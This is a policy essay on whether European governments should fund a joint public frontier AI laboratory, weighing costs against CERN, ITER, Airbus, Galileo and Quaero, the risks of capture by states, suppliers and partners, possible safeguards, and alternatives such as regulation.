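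Whether a project is useful is a separate question from whether it keeps its costs down. A particle accelerator can run far over budget and still be worth what it cost. A public laboratory could train an excellent Finnish model for half of what a company would spend and still be nearly useless if Finns went on using ChatGPT. This is a real danger. Tan and colleagues report that in July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Mistral's Le Chat had less than 4% even in France.

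Critics of public projects usually point to overruns and delays, while defenders point to discoveries and industries that would not otherwise exist. Both can be right about the same project, because its cost and the value of its results are separate questions.

### When private owners do better

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. Their main example is prisons. A contract can specify how many meals prisoners get, but it can't set rules for every situation in which a guard might use force. The prison's owner decides whatever the contract doesn't cover.

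In their model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by *b*(*e*). The manager can also put effort *i* into improving quality, which adds *β*(*i*) after its costs. Neither change breaks the contract. The best result for society comes from maximising the gains minus the harm and the effort:

−*b*(*e*) + *c*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving. To get paid for better quality, the owner has to renegotiate with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The private owner therefore maximises:

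*c*(*e*) + ½*β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

The private owner's payoff doesn't include the harm *b*(*e*), so the owner cuts costs too far. Since the owner gets only half the gain from better quality, they also do too little to improve it.

A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, so the harm counts. But the government could replace the manager and still use part of the idea. The manager can bargain only over the share *λ*, between 0 and 1, that would be lost if they left, and gets half of that. The public manager maximises:

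(*λ*/2) × [−*b*(*e*) + *c*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)] − *e* − *i*

Public managers therefore do too little of everything. In this model private provision always costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower. Public provision is better when the harm from cost-cutting cancels most of the savings and either quality improvements matter little or public managers are hard to replace.

An invented example shows how the result can change. Suppose spending €*x* million on cutting costs saves €20√*x* million, spending €*x* million on quality adds €20√*x* million in value, and *λ* is one half. In the last row, spending on quality adds twice as much value.

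| Share of savings cancelled by lower quality | Return on quality improvements | Net gain with a private owner (€ million) | Net gain with a public owner (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Normal | 155 | 79 |
| 80% | Normal | 15 | 46 |
| 80% | Doubled | 240 | 177 |

When lower quality cancels 80% of the savings, the private owner spends €100 million to save €200 million and does €160 million of harm, so society loses €60 million on the cost-cutting. The public owner cuts costs much less, so public ownership is better for society. If the return on quality doubles, the ranking reverses again and private ownership is better, even though the private owner does just as much harm as before.

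### Applying the model to frontier AI

An AI developer can save money by testing a model less before release, using less computation for each answer, or employing fewer people to look for misuse. Hart and colleagues treat regulation as a kind of contract, so good safety rules would reduce the harm from these cuts. But nobody knows how to write rules that cover everything a new model might do, and the remaining harm could be very large. Improvements in quality are also extremely valuable, since they include new medicines and better science.

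Frontier AI therefore probably belongs near the last row of the table, where the answer depends on numbers that nobody has. If the return on quality were about 40% above normal instead of double, private and public ownership would come out almost equal.

In their own examples, they favour private companies for designing weapons, because innovation matters and a government can test whether a weapon performs as promised. But they favour public ownership of the armed forces, because a private army could refuse to act in an emergency until the government paid more. A chatbot that drafts letters is more like the weapon, while a system that a government relied on to defend its networks would be more like the army.

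Competition strengthens the case for private supply. If customers can judge quality and switch easily, a company that lowers quality to save money loses business. But competition protects the quality that users notice, such as how well ChatGPT drafts a letter, much better than it protects everyone else's safety.

The model also describes a different choice from the one these governments face. It compares two possible owners of one facility, whereas a joint laboratory would be an additional facility, and OpenAI would still have the same reasons to cut corners. It also assumes a single government that acts for society, while a joint laboratory would have several governments with different aims. The founders can still learn from it that their managers may have little reason to innovate unless they share in the rewards.

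### Sharing the cost of training

The economic argument for a joint laboratory is that several countries can share the fixed cost of training a model and then run their own copies. But working together also adds costs.

Suppose that training a model costs a state *F* on its own, that *n* states work together, and that working together adds a share *k* to the cost, for meetings, translation and compromises. If they split the bill equally, each pays:

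*F*(1 + *k*)/*n*

If a model costs €2 billion and cooperation among seven states adds 50%, the joint project costs €3 billion, or about €429 million per state. Seven separate projects would cost €14 billion. Pooling would still be cheaper if cooperation multiplied the cost of the model by six.

But this comparison overstates the savings, because it assumes that all seven states would otherwise build their own models. Luxembourg surely wouldn't. If only France and Germany would, pooling saves €1 billion instead of €11 billion. If only France would, the joint project costs taxpayers €1 billion more in total than a French model, although each state pays less than France would have paid alone. The extra €1 billion might still be worthwhile, since it would give six more countries a model and a say in how it was made, but the project would not save money.

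Adding members doesn't always lower each state's bill. If the extra cost comes from disagreements between pairs of states, it grows quickly, because seven states form 21 pairs and 14 states form 91. If each pair adds the same amount and *k* is still 0.5 with seven members, each state's bill is lowest with nine members, at about €413 million, and rises to €452 million with 14. This supports Tan and colleagues' advice to start with four laboratories rather than 20.

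Spending too little can also be wasteful. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues criticise a European language-model consortium that divided a budget of less than €100 million among 16 countries, or about €6 million each. They argue that in a market where most users choose the best product, a slightly worse model may attract almost no one, so a very large investment is the cautious choice. This is a good reason not to spread money thinly, but a weaker reason to spend €30 billion, because governments would lose far more if the large project also failed to attract users. They would do better to increase its budget in stages as they learned whether people used its models.

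### Buying access instead

A government that wants AI for its hospitals can buy it from a company instead of building a model. The company's price covers the cost of running the model, plus a margin for training and profit. A public laboratory would also have to pay running costs, so building a model saves only the margin.

If the margin is €60 per user per year and a new model stays useful for one year, the seven states would need 50 million users, nearly one in five of their residents, to recover their €3 billion. If the model stayed useful for two years, they would need 25 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why savings can't justify a laboratory with few users.

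Open-weight models make this even harder, because any hosting company can run one and competition should keep the margin low. With a margin of €6 per user, the laboratory would need 500 million users in a year, almost twice the population of the seven states.

Waiting can also save a government a lot of money. Juijn and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, performed about as well as the original GPT-4 of March 2023 for between a hundredth and a two-hundredth of the price. A government that had spent the 16 months between the two releases building its own equivalent of GPT-4 would have finished just as a similar model became available at that price.

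For ordinary use, buying AI is probably cheaper than building it. But buyers don't normally get a guarantee that the seller's government will allow the service to continue, or any control over how the company trains its next model. A public laboratory's extra cost has to be justified by the continued access and control it would provide.

### CERN and ITER

Supporters of joint AI projects often point to CERN, which 25 member states finance. According to CERN's *2026 annual contributions*, they will pay 1,232 million Swiss francs this year, with shares ranging from 20% for Germany to 0.2% for Estonia. CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, smashes particles together in a 27-kilometre ring. According to CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider*, the member states approved it in December 1994 and it started in September 2008. A faulty connection damaged it nine days later, and it did not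 run again until late 2009. In 2012 physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson, a particle predicted in 1964. CERN puts its own spending on the collider's construction at 6.5 billion francs, including staff.

In 2001 CERN announced that the collider was over budget and that it needed another 850 million francs. In *Changing the culture of big science* (2002), Maiani, then CERN's director-general, put this at 18% of the material cost and thought it not excessive for such a complex project. *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (Physics Today, 2001) compared it with the original allotment of 2.6 billion francs, of which it is about a third. That allotment had included no reserve for unexpected costs.

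An outside review blamed CERN's managers for the cost overrun on its collider. CERN covered the overrun by delaying the collider, spreading out the payments and cutting other research, which some of its physicists thought might ruin the laboratory. Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) reports that CERN had left staff salaries out of its cost calculations, which distorted its choices between doing work itself and paying a contractor. The EFAI laboratory could make a similar mistake, because its founders plan to give it computing time rather than the money to buy it, and researchers may waste machine hours that appear to cost nothing.

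*Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016) estimates a 90% chance that the collider's benefits would exceed its cost, with an expected surplus of €2.9 billion. It puts the total cost from 1993 to 2025 at €13.5 billion, including operations and experiments but not scientists' pay, which it sets against the value of their publications. The benefits include higher salaries for people who trained there, gains to suppliers, visitors' enjoyment, and what taxpayers said they would pay for new knowledge. The estimate leaves out any future use of the discoveries because nobody can predict it.

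CERN is respectable evidence that an expensive public laboratory can be worth having, although people's answers about what they would pay for knowledge are uncertain, and other advanced projects also train engineers and help suppliers. The evidence doesn't transfer easily to AI. No company would have built the collider, so Europe would have lost its discoveries without CERN. AI companies already train engineers and make discoveries, so the benefits of a public AI laboratory are only those it adds to what companies would do anyway.

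ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is the usual example of waste. China, Europe, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States are building it together to show that a fusion reactor can produce ten times as much power as the heating it needs. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* sets out the history:

| Year | What happened |
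|---|---|
| 1985 | Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agree to develop fusion energy |
| 1998 | The United States withdraws because of the €10 billion price |
| 2001 | A smaller design halves the price to €5 billion |
| 2003–2005 | The partners argue over the site for 18 months |
| 2006 | A treaty establishes the organisation |
| 2010 | The estimate reaches about €15 billion |
| 2016 | A new plan sets first operation for 2025 |
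| 2024 | Another plan moves it to 2034, with full fusion fuel in 2039, at an extra cost of €5 billion |

EU auditors now estimate Europe's share of ITER's cost at €25.8 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026). AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program* notes that the American share had already risen from $1.1 billion in 2005 to $3.9 billion by 2014.

Part of the explanation is that ITER is the first machine of its kind. CERN had already built several accelerators when it began the collider, and it reused an existing tunnel. But ITER's members also chose an expensive way of working together. They mostly make the parts themselves, each through its own agency, instead of giving the central organisation money to buy them. This lets each country's industry learn the technology. Europe made ten of the large magnet coils that surround the reactor and Japan made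 nine, while six members produced the superconducting wire for them. Because members contribute mostly in kind, ITER has to state its costs in a virtual currency, which Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* describes.

Its managers also lacked the power to settle disputes. Science (2014) reported that national agencies sometimes went behind their backs to the governing council, which acted only when its members were unanimous. A critical assessment in 2013 found that politics often influenced the council's votes.

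ITER's record has since improved. In *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025), its director-general describes reorganised management and revised contracts, and says the project is on schedule and within budget. The schedule had just been extended by nine years, which made it easier to meet, but World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main sections in July, almost six months early. Better management evidently helped, though it couldn't make up for the decades already lost. Nobody will know for years whether the reactor works as intended.

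### Airbus, Galileo and Quaero

Airbus had to please customers who could buy from other manufacturers. France and Germany agreed in 1969 to build its first aircraft, the A300, and airlines began flying it in 1974. It sold badly for several years, but the governments kept paying. By 2003 Airbus was delivering more aircraft a year than Boeing. Tan and colleagues attribute this success to public finance, governments' promises to buy, and a division of labour in which, for example, Britain built wings and Spain built tail sections.

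Airbus's commercial success doesn't prove that taxpayers got good value. The economists Damien Neven and Paul Seabright estimated in *European Industrial Policy: The Airbus Case* (1995) that Europe would earn a reasonable return, but largely by taking profits from American manufacturers, and that Airbus had lowered aircraft prices only modestly. Airbus also made expensive mistakes even after it had gained experience. It delivered only 251 of its giant A380s before it stopped making them in 2021.

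Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, went badly over budget and still produced something useful. The EU planned to have it working by 2008, with private companies paying two-thirds of the cost of deploying the satellites. Negotiations collapsed in 2007 after the companies and governments could not agree on who would bear the risks. The European Court of Auditors concluded in *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) that the partnership was poorly prepared and unrealistic. Taxpayers then paid for the whole system. The EU budgeted €3.4 billion for 2007–2013 and about €7 billion for 2014–2020, including a smaller companion system. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, eight years late.

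Most new phones now use Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, though the American GPS was already free. Cheaper navigation therefore can't justify Galileo's cost. Its main advantages are greater accuracy and a service that Washington doesn't control. The argument for public AI is very similar when good models are free to download. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, most people didn't notice because their phones also received GPS. Galileo would protect them in the same way if GPS failed. A public AI model might likewise be most useful as one of several that people could use.

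Quaero was a much smaller project than ITER and wasted far less money than ITER's overruns did, but its result was worse. In 2005 the French president, Jacques Chirac, and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, announced it as a European search engine, and French politicians presented it as an answer to Google. The partners disagreed about what to build, and Germany left at the end of 2006 to start its own research programme, Theseus. The European Commission approved €99 million of French aid for Quaero in March 2008, when Google already dominated the market. By the time the programme ended in 2013, it had paid for useful research on searching speech, images and video, but its main failure was that it had not produced a search engine that the public used.

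### What AI shares with these projects

Three conditions help explain the different results: whether the project had users who wanted its product, whether someone could settle disputes among the partners, and whether the product stayed useful long enough to make up for a slow start.

| Project | Users | Someone could settle disputes | Useful for decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's collider | Particle physicists | Yes | Yes |
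| Airbus | Airlines, though few at first | Mostly | Yes |
| ITER | Fusion researchers | Not for many years | Unknown |
| Galileo | Phone owners and governments | Only after 2007 | Yes |
| Quaero | No agreed group | No | No |
| A frontier AI laboratory | Public services, if they commit to it | If its charter allows it | No |

Five famous projects can't prove a general rule, and several of these entries are debatable. But the last column points to a serious difference between AI and the successes. The collider took 14 years to build and has had no rival since. An airline can fly the same aircraft for 20 years or more. Galileo could arrive eight years late because people still needed satellite positioning. A language model may be out of date within a year, so governments would have to pay the fixed cost repeatedly. A delay that hardly mattered to CERN could ruin a laboratory that sold models.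 In this respect, AI is most like search, where Quaero failed.

A public AI laboratory also has two advantages that ITER lacked. It can buy standard chips instead of asking each member to manufacture part of a unique machine, and every member can have a complete copy of the finished model. The founders could lose the first advantage if they contributed computing time on different national supercomputers, a milder version of ITER's contributions in kind. Paying in cash would let one manager choose the machines. Governments could also secure early users, as they did for Airbus, by committing some of their own hospitals and ministries to try the models. Those institutions should be free to stop using a bad model, because forced use would hide the most important failure, which is a model that users would not choose.

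Governments could abandon a failed AI laboratory more easily than a half-built reactor. Of the €31.5 billion in Juijn and colleagues' three-year budget, €24.5 billion is for chips, networks and buildings, which they suggest renting out if the research fails. Chips lose value quickly, so rent would recover only part of the money. If it recovered 40% of the €24.5 billion, governments would still lose nearly €22 billion of the total budget. They would lose much less by building in stages and setting beforehand a minimum number of users below which they would stop.

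## The objection that a public lab would be captured

A public body is captured when it is steered towards the interests of a narrow group that it should serve impartially or control. This could happen to a public laboratory even if it spent its money carefully. Suppose a laboratory chose a company's chips because the company helped to fund the laboratory, and kept buying them when a rival's were better. The company would have captured the laboratory's purchasing, and taxpayers would be supporting the kind of private power that public AI is meant to limit.

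Capture can happen without corruption. A council member who takes a bribe breaks the law, perhaps only once, but honest officials can favour a company for years because it supplies most of their information or because they hope to work there. Lobbying is a usually lawful attempt to persuade, and the lobbyist may be right. It has led to capture if the laboratory keeps siding with the lobbyist whatever the evidence. Ordinary democratic pressure comes openly from people with a right to apply it. If a new Dutch parliament tells its minister to press for more medical research, this is not capture, even if the researchers hate the result. A minister who quietly asks the laboratory to hire a donor's firm is acting without voters' authority.

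Daniel Carpenter and David Moss propose a demanding test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it towards a particular group's interest, and that the group acted to cause the shift. Almost everything a laboratory buys or publishes will benefit some company, so the benefit alone is weak evidence of capture.

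### Why small groups often win

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few people with a lot to gain often defeat many people who each have a little to lose. Suppose a purchasing rule costs the seven founders of the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) €50 million a year and brings one supplier €40 million in extra profit. Each of the 272 million residents loses about 18 cents. The supplier could spend millions defending the rule and still profit, while a resident would lose more than 18 cents' worth of time just reading about it. Even residents who cared would be tempted to leave campaigning against the rule to others, since they would benefit from its success whether or not they helped.

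George Stigler applied similar reasoning to government in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want by offering politicians votes and money. He tested this partly with the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced more competition from trucks.

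Small groups don't always win. The US Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980 over the objections of most of the companies that benefited from the old rules. Politicians can gain by taking up a widely shared interest if the public is paying attention. The public will probably pay attention to an AI laboratory when it opens and when something goes wrong, but hardly anyone will notice how it words the specifications for its next chips.

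### Member states and geographic return

Member governments could capture a laboratory by using it to create jobs and contracts at home. Geographic return makes this official policy by giving each member contracts or jobs in proportion to what it pays in. The European Space Agency (ESA), the best-known example, divides each country's share of the agency's contracts by its share of the contributions and aims for a ratio of 1.

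Suppose three states give a laboratory €1 billion to buy computing power, whose price varies with the cost of electricity. The numbers are invented.

| | Northern state | Central state | Southern state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment (€ million) | 200 | 500 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Price per unit (€ million) | 10 | 12.5 | 15 | |
| Units if the laboratory buys from the cheapest supplier | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
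| Units with full geographic return | 20 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

The rule reduces the laboratory's computing power by a fifth. If it guaranteed each state only half of its payment in contracts and let the laboratory spend the rest freely, the total would be 90 units. But the rule may persuade states to pay. If the southern state would leave without it, the other two would have €700 million, which would buy 70 units from the cheapest supplier. Full geographic return would then provide more computing power than open competition. Whether the rule is wasteful therefore depends on how much money it attracts.

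ESA's record fits both sides of this argument. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed geographic return for fragmented supply chains, duplicated facilities and contracts that didn't go to the most competitive firms, and recommended phasing it out. ESA's Ariane 6 rocket, which uses suppliers in 13 countries, first flew in July 2024, four years late, and governments have agreed to subsidise it by up to €340 million a year. The pandemic and technical problems also caused delays, so geographic return isn't solely to blame. But ESA's members pledged a record €22.1 billion in November 2025, much of it for optional programmes, and many members expected contracts in return.

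Josef Aschbacher, ESA's director general, has suggested reversing the order, so that companies compete first and each government then contributes according to how much its companies have won. This would keep the link between payments and contracts without forcing ESA to choose a worse supplier, although a government whose companies did badly might pay very little.

The EU's planned AI gigafactories have a looser version of geographic return. Each state must tie its financial support to a site on its own territory, according to the preliminary slides for bidders in EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* adds that if a gigafactory has sites in several countries, each state has to support only those on its own territory. Governments also think about what they will get back. When bidding opened in July, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*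 reported that Germany wanted a fair share of the subsidies.

EFAI could end up with geographic return without adopting it as a policy. Its founders plan to contribute time on public computers. If each country provides that time on machines at home, its contribution stays in the country. The clearest sign that member states had captured a laboratory would be contracts that followed their payments more closely than price or quality, but if members contribute in kind, there may be no contracts to compare.

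### Chip and cloud suppliers

A supplier could capture a laboratory by making it expensive to switch to another supplier. It might offer cheap chips and send engineers to help with the software. After two years, the laboratory's programs would run well only on those chips, and its staff would sincerely advise the council to buy more of them. Warning signs would include tenders with a single bidder and specifications that only one company can meet.

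In March 2026, the European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* warned that Europe could spend billions on gigafactories and deepen its dependence on foreign cloud companies. The Forum asked the EU to assess whether a foreign cloud company's role in a bid would create such dependence, and to reject any consortium that such a company dominated. It also asked the EU to reserve computing time for European users, with priority for start-ups, smaller companies and research institutions.

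The Forum represents more than 3,000 European AI entrepreneurs, who would face less competition and get more computing time if the EU agreed, so it is the kind of organised group that Olson described. The warning may still be right. *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) cites an estimate that American providers receive 83% of the €264 billion Europe spends each year on cloud services and software.

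The bidding terms in the June slides meet some of the Forum's demands. A company established and controlled in the EU must lead each consortium, and subcontractors must not be subject to foreign laws that apply across borders. But the terms also let a consortium take on "anchor customers", such as big international cloud companies, and these customers can keep control of the computing capacity they rent.

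Anchor customers could become powerful because the public buys only part of each gigafactory's capacity. The Council's gigafactory regulation of January 2026 limits the EU's contribution to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and requires the participating states to at least match it. Each of them gets computing time in proportion to what it pays. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) says that the public contribution will be a guarantee to buy this time. If a gigafactory has 100,000 chips and the public pays for 34% of them, the owners must find customers for the other 66,000. An American cloud company that rented 50,000 would provide about half of the gigafactory's income, so the European company in charge would find it hard to refuse that customer's demands.

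Suppliers can also get help from their home governments. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that the European Commission signed letters of intent with the American chipmakers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to follow up on the EU's trade deal with the United States. The letters are meant to secure chips that Europe needs. But if governments agreed in trade talks to prefer certain suppliers, a laboratory's conflict-of-interest rules could do nothing about it.

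### The private partners in EFAI

Most of EFAI's announced cash is to come from companies, including AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl.

EFAI's legal form limits what this money can buy. The 2022 law on European Digital Infrastructure Consortiums lets private bodies become members if the statutes allow it, but the member states must hold a majority of the votes, even if EFAI otherwise allocates votes by contribution. As a non-profit body, EFAI would pay companies no profits, and its commitment to open science should let their competitors read its results. The statutes will have to settle questions such as whether partners see results early, get licences to use them, or help choose research projects.

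Partners could also have influence without formal rights. EFAI can't pay salaries with the states' computing time. If one company supplied half of the average €160 million a year that the private partners have promised, EFAI's director would probably worry more about hints that the company might not renew its funding than about its vote.

Both companies have other interests in EFAI's decisions. Schwarz Digits sells cloud services and, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, is competing for gigafactory subsidies. Kelly (2026) reports in *Bull and Schwarz Digits are teaming up* that it plans to develop AI and cloud infrastructure with the French computer maker Bull. The European AI Forum lists Schwarz Digits' parent group among the supporters of Cohere's takeover of the German AI developer Aleph Alpha. Companies linked to Schwarz could therefore fund EFAI, rent computers to it and compete with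 the start-ups that come out of it.

AMD makes the chips for LUMI-AI, the Finnish supercomputer, and would gain if EFAI's free software ran best on them. It may also care about what EFAI studies. In September, Euronews' *Nvidia-Rivale AMD setzt 8,2 Milliarden Dollar auf „Godmother of AI“* (2026) reported that AMD was betting $8.2 billion on virtual worlds and on the scientist known as the "godmother of AI". MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists world models, which predict how an environment will change, among the early priorities for a planned non-profit European laboratory that appears to be EFAI. Many researchers outside AMD also find world models promising, so this overlap is a reason for disclosure but not evidence of capture.

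EFAI's committee of scientific advisers includes Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). The committee could help expose capture if it published its advice, because outsiders could then see when EFAI had rejected that advice and chosen a project that suited a partner.

Companies could gain most when a project leaves the laboratory. The Élysée says EFAI should help create a new generation of European start-ups. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, an assessment by the Centre for Future Generations of earlier plans for a European non-profit laboratory, approves of handing over successful projects once "private capital can take over". If a partner could buy them cheaply before anyone else, it would profit from risky research that taxpayers had paid for. Tarkowski and Sieker similarly fear that another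 EU programme will mainly subsidise private firms, and suggest that public control may require the public to hold majority stakes in successful innovations. Open bidding for the laboratory's projects would be a milder remedy.

### Security services, staff and ruling parties

Security services are hard to keep out of a public AI laboratory, because it may need their help against spies. The American standards agency NIST relied on the National Security Agency (NSA) for advice on cryptography, and in 2006 it approved a random number generator that the NSA had designed. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in it could have built in a back door. NIST advised people to stop using it in 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had done so. Outsiders found the weakness because NIST had published the design, and they would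 have had much less chance of finding one in a secret model.

Defence ministries can also gain influence by paying for it openly. In February 2026, the Dutch defence ministry contributed €30 million to explore military uses of a planned Dutch AI factory, according to the European AI Forum. Democracies need armed forces, so this isn't capture. It could become capture if military work took computing time promised to hospitals, or if the ministry's demands for secrecy spread to civilian research. A growing share of unpublished projects would be a sign of this.

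A laboratory's own staff may want to run it for their own benefit. Researchers might prefer work that makes them famous to the dull work of making a model reliable in Finnish hospitals. Comparing what public services asked for with what the laboratory did would show this. Researchers might also favour projects they hope to turn into their own companies, and a register of staff's outside interests would help to show that.

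Staff can also overrule directors by threatening to leave together. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The staff may have been right about Altman, but many owned valuable stakes in the company, whereas the board's duty was to humanity. Employees of a public laboratory would have no shares to protect, but they would still have other employers to go to.

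A ruling party might want the laboratory's help to watch its opponents or win an election. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone had hacked the Polish politician Krzysztof Brejza's phone with Pegasus spyware 33 times in 2019, while Brejza was running the main opposition campaign. Poland's government at the time had bought Pegasus but denied using it against political opponents. The money came from a justice ministry fund meant mainly to help victims of crime, and Poland's public auditors had found the payment.

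A party could misuse a publicly downloadable model without capturing a laboratory. It might still want the laboratory to build a better tool, such as a system that identifies persuadable voters, and to describe the work as research on disinformation. The warning signs would be a tool built for one ministry outside the published programme, or pressure to drop research that could expose how the tool is used.

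### Private laboratories have captors too

Defenders of public AI can reply that private laboratories are no less vulnerable to capture. Their investors expect a return, and their home governments can put pressure on them, as the US government did when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026.

The reply is good, but the two cases aren't quite parallel. A company that puts its investors first is largely doing what companies exist to do, while a public laboratory that puts its funders first is breaking its promise to the public. This gives people grounds to complain about the laboratory, and perhaps to sue it, that they wouldn't have against a company. But a captured public laboratory may do more harm than a self-interested company, because people are more likely to trust it and taxpayers can't stop paying for it.

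A public lab can be useful without being perfectly independent. If AMD had too much influence over EFAI and Microsoft had too much over OpenAI, a hospital might still be safer with access to both labs than to only one. A second lab helps much less if both depend on the same company or government.

### Whether governments would check one another

Bengio wants multilateral checks on laboratories, and member governments do check one another well when one's gain threatens the others. If a Polish government wanted a surveillance tool, the Dutch and Finnish governments would have little reason to help and good reasons to object.

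Majority votes are a poor check when members can trade favours. The economist Gordon Tullock described the problem in *Problems of Majority Voting* (1959), with the example of farmers voting on repairs to one another's roads. Suppose each of seven states wants the laboratory to fund a local project that costs €42 million and is worth €30 million to that state and nothing to the others. If the states split all costs equally, each pays €6 million per project. On its own, any project would lose by six votes to one. But four states could agree to vote for one another's projects. Each of the four would then pay €24 million and receive €30 million in benefits, a gain of €6 million. The other three would lose €24 million each, and the seven states together would lose €48 million.

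Requiring unanimity would stop this deal, because the three losers would refuse. The states couldn't save it by including everyone, because if all seven projects went ahead, each state would pay €42 million for a benefit of €30 million. But a veto would also let a state demand a favour in return for approving something useful. CFG wants European laboratories to move away from consensus because it makes them slow. A better solution is to keep decisions about individual contracts and projects away from the council, so that governments have fewer favours to trade.

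Security services may be harder for governments to check, because they cooperate closely across borders. A Dutch service might support a secret request from its French counterpart in exchange for intelligence, without either parliament knowing.

### Safeguards and what they cost

No single safeguard would stop every captor.

| Safeguard | Captors it does most to stop | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
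| Fixed mission | Ruling parties, and staff who prefer other work | Slower changes of direction |
| Independent directors | Member states and private partners | A slow appointment, then very little |
| Open accounts | Suppliers, and states seeking contracts | Some days or weeks for each large purchase |
| Limit on any one funder | Private partners | Slower fundraising |
| Outside audit | Security services, suppliers and staff | None after the event, but weeks before a release |
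| Exit rights | A group of states that controls the council | Delay when a member threatens to leave |

A fixed mission should list what the laboratory may not do, such as building tools to monitor political opponents, because a vague promise to serve the public would exclude almost nothing. The founders could require six of the seven states to agree to any change, which would stop one government from redirecting the laboratory but make it slow to respond when AI changes. The Council's regulation includes a weaker safeguard for gigafactories. A body made up of the Commission and the funding states must approve any significant change in a gigafactory's strategic purpose and any change of control that affects the public funders' interests.

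Independent directors need long, fixed terms so that nobody can punish them for an unwelcome decision. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve for eight years and can't be reappointed. Governments can still bargain over who gets the job. In 1998, France held up the appointment of the bank's first president, Wim Duisenberg, until he agreed to leave early. A Frenchman took over in 2003. A selection panel of scientists and public users could make such deals harder by giving governments a shortlist.

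Open accounts would let journalists and losing bidders look for contracts that make no sense. The laboratory should publish who bid, what each bidder offered and why the winner was chosen. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026), a study of EU spending on AI, describes difficulties in analysing the available data on public and private money. The laboratory therefore shouldn't assume that existing EU reports will be enough. Some suppliers offer discounts only if the price stays secret, so publishing prices may mean the laboratory pays more.

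Limiting each funder's share would reduce the threat of withdrawal. If no company could provide more than a fifth of the laboratory's cash, losing one would harm the laboratory, but it could survive. The limit should also count chips and engineers provided for free, and treat companies with the same owner as one funder. Applying it from the first day could delay the opening, so the founders might phase it in over three years.

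Auditors should examine models and computing logs as well as bank accounts. The gigafactory regulation requires a yearly audit report and data on how the EU's share of computing time was used, which could show that a favoured user was getting too much but not that a model had a back door. To look for back doors, the laboratory would need outside testers with access to the weights and training records, some with security clearance. The regulation also requires stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest when a supplier belongs to the consortium, and EFAI could adopt the same rule for its partners.

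Exit rights protect a member from a council that others control, especially if the member can leave with a working copy of the model. But they can also help a large funder capture the laboratory. If Germany supplied a third of the budget and could leave at once, its threats to leave would be hard to ignore. Requiring two years' notice, with payments continuing in the meantime, would weaken those threats while still allowing members to leave.

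If a release needed approval from the council, the auditors and a funders' committee in turn, and each took six weeks, the safeguards against capture would delay it by more than four months. Most safeguards don't require approval before each decision. The founders can set the mission, the directors' terms and the funding limit once, and the laboratory can publish its accounts after signing a contract. Approval in advance makes sense for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model or selling a research project to a partner.

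## Whether regulation, open models or bargaining would do instead

Even a well-run joint laboratory is worth building only if no cheaper option would do as much for legitimacy, resilience and equity. Governments could instead regulate private developers, use their power as buyers, rely on open-weight models, bargain for access to American models, or each build their own laboratory.

### Regulation and competition law

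Regulation meets the legitimacy objection most directly, because it applies to the companies whose power is in dispute. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models sold in Europe, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A public laboratory would have no such power over companies like OpenAI, however well it tested its own models.

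Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) argue in *An Alternative to Regulation* that public AI can do things that rules can't. Their main point is that officials who build and run a model learn things they would never learn by supervising companies, even if the state regulated AI as heavily as it regulates electricity. They also think public AI can involve citizens more. Drafting rules for an industry is usually technical work for a small elite, whereas people can use a public model, see what the government has done and have an enforceable say in it. Researchers could study the inner workings of a very large model, which companies seldom allow. Businesses that build on AI would have a stable basic service if a private company suddenly changed its policies.

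Vincent and colleagues present public AI as both a complement and an alternative to regulation, and they admit that regulation avoids some of public AI's drawbacks. A public service has to be good enough to compete with private ones or nobody will use it, and its users may sue it.

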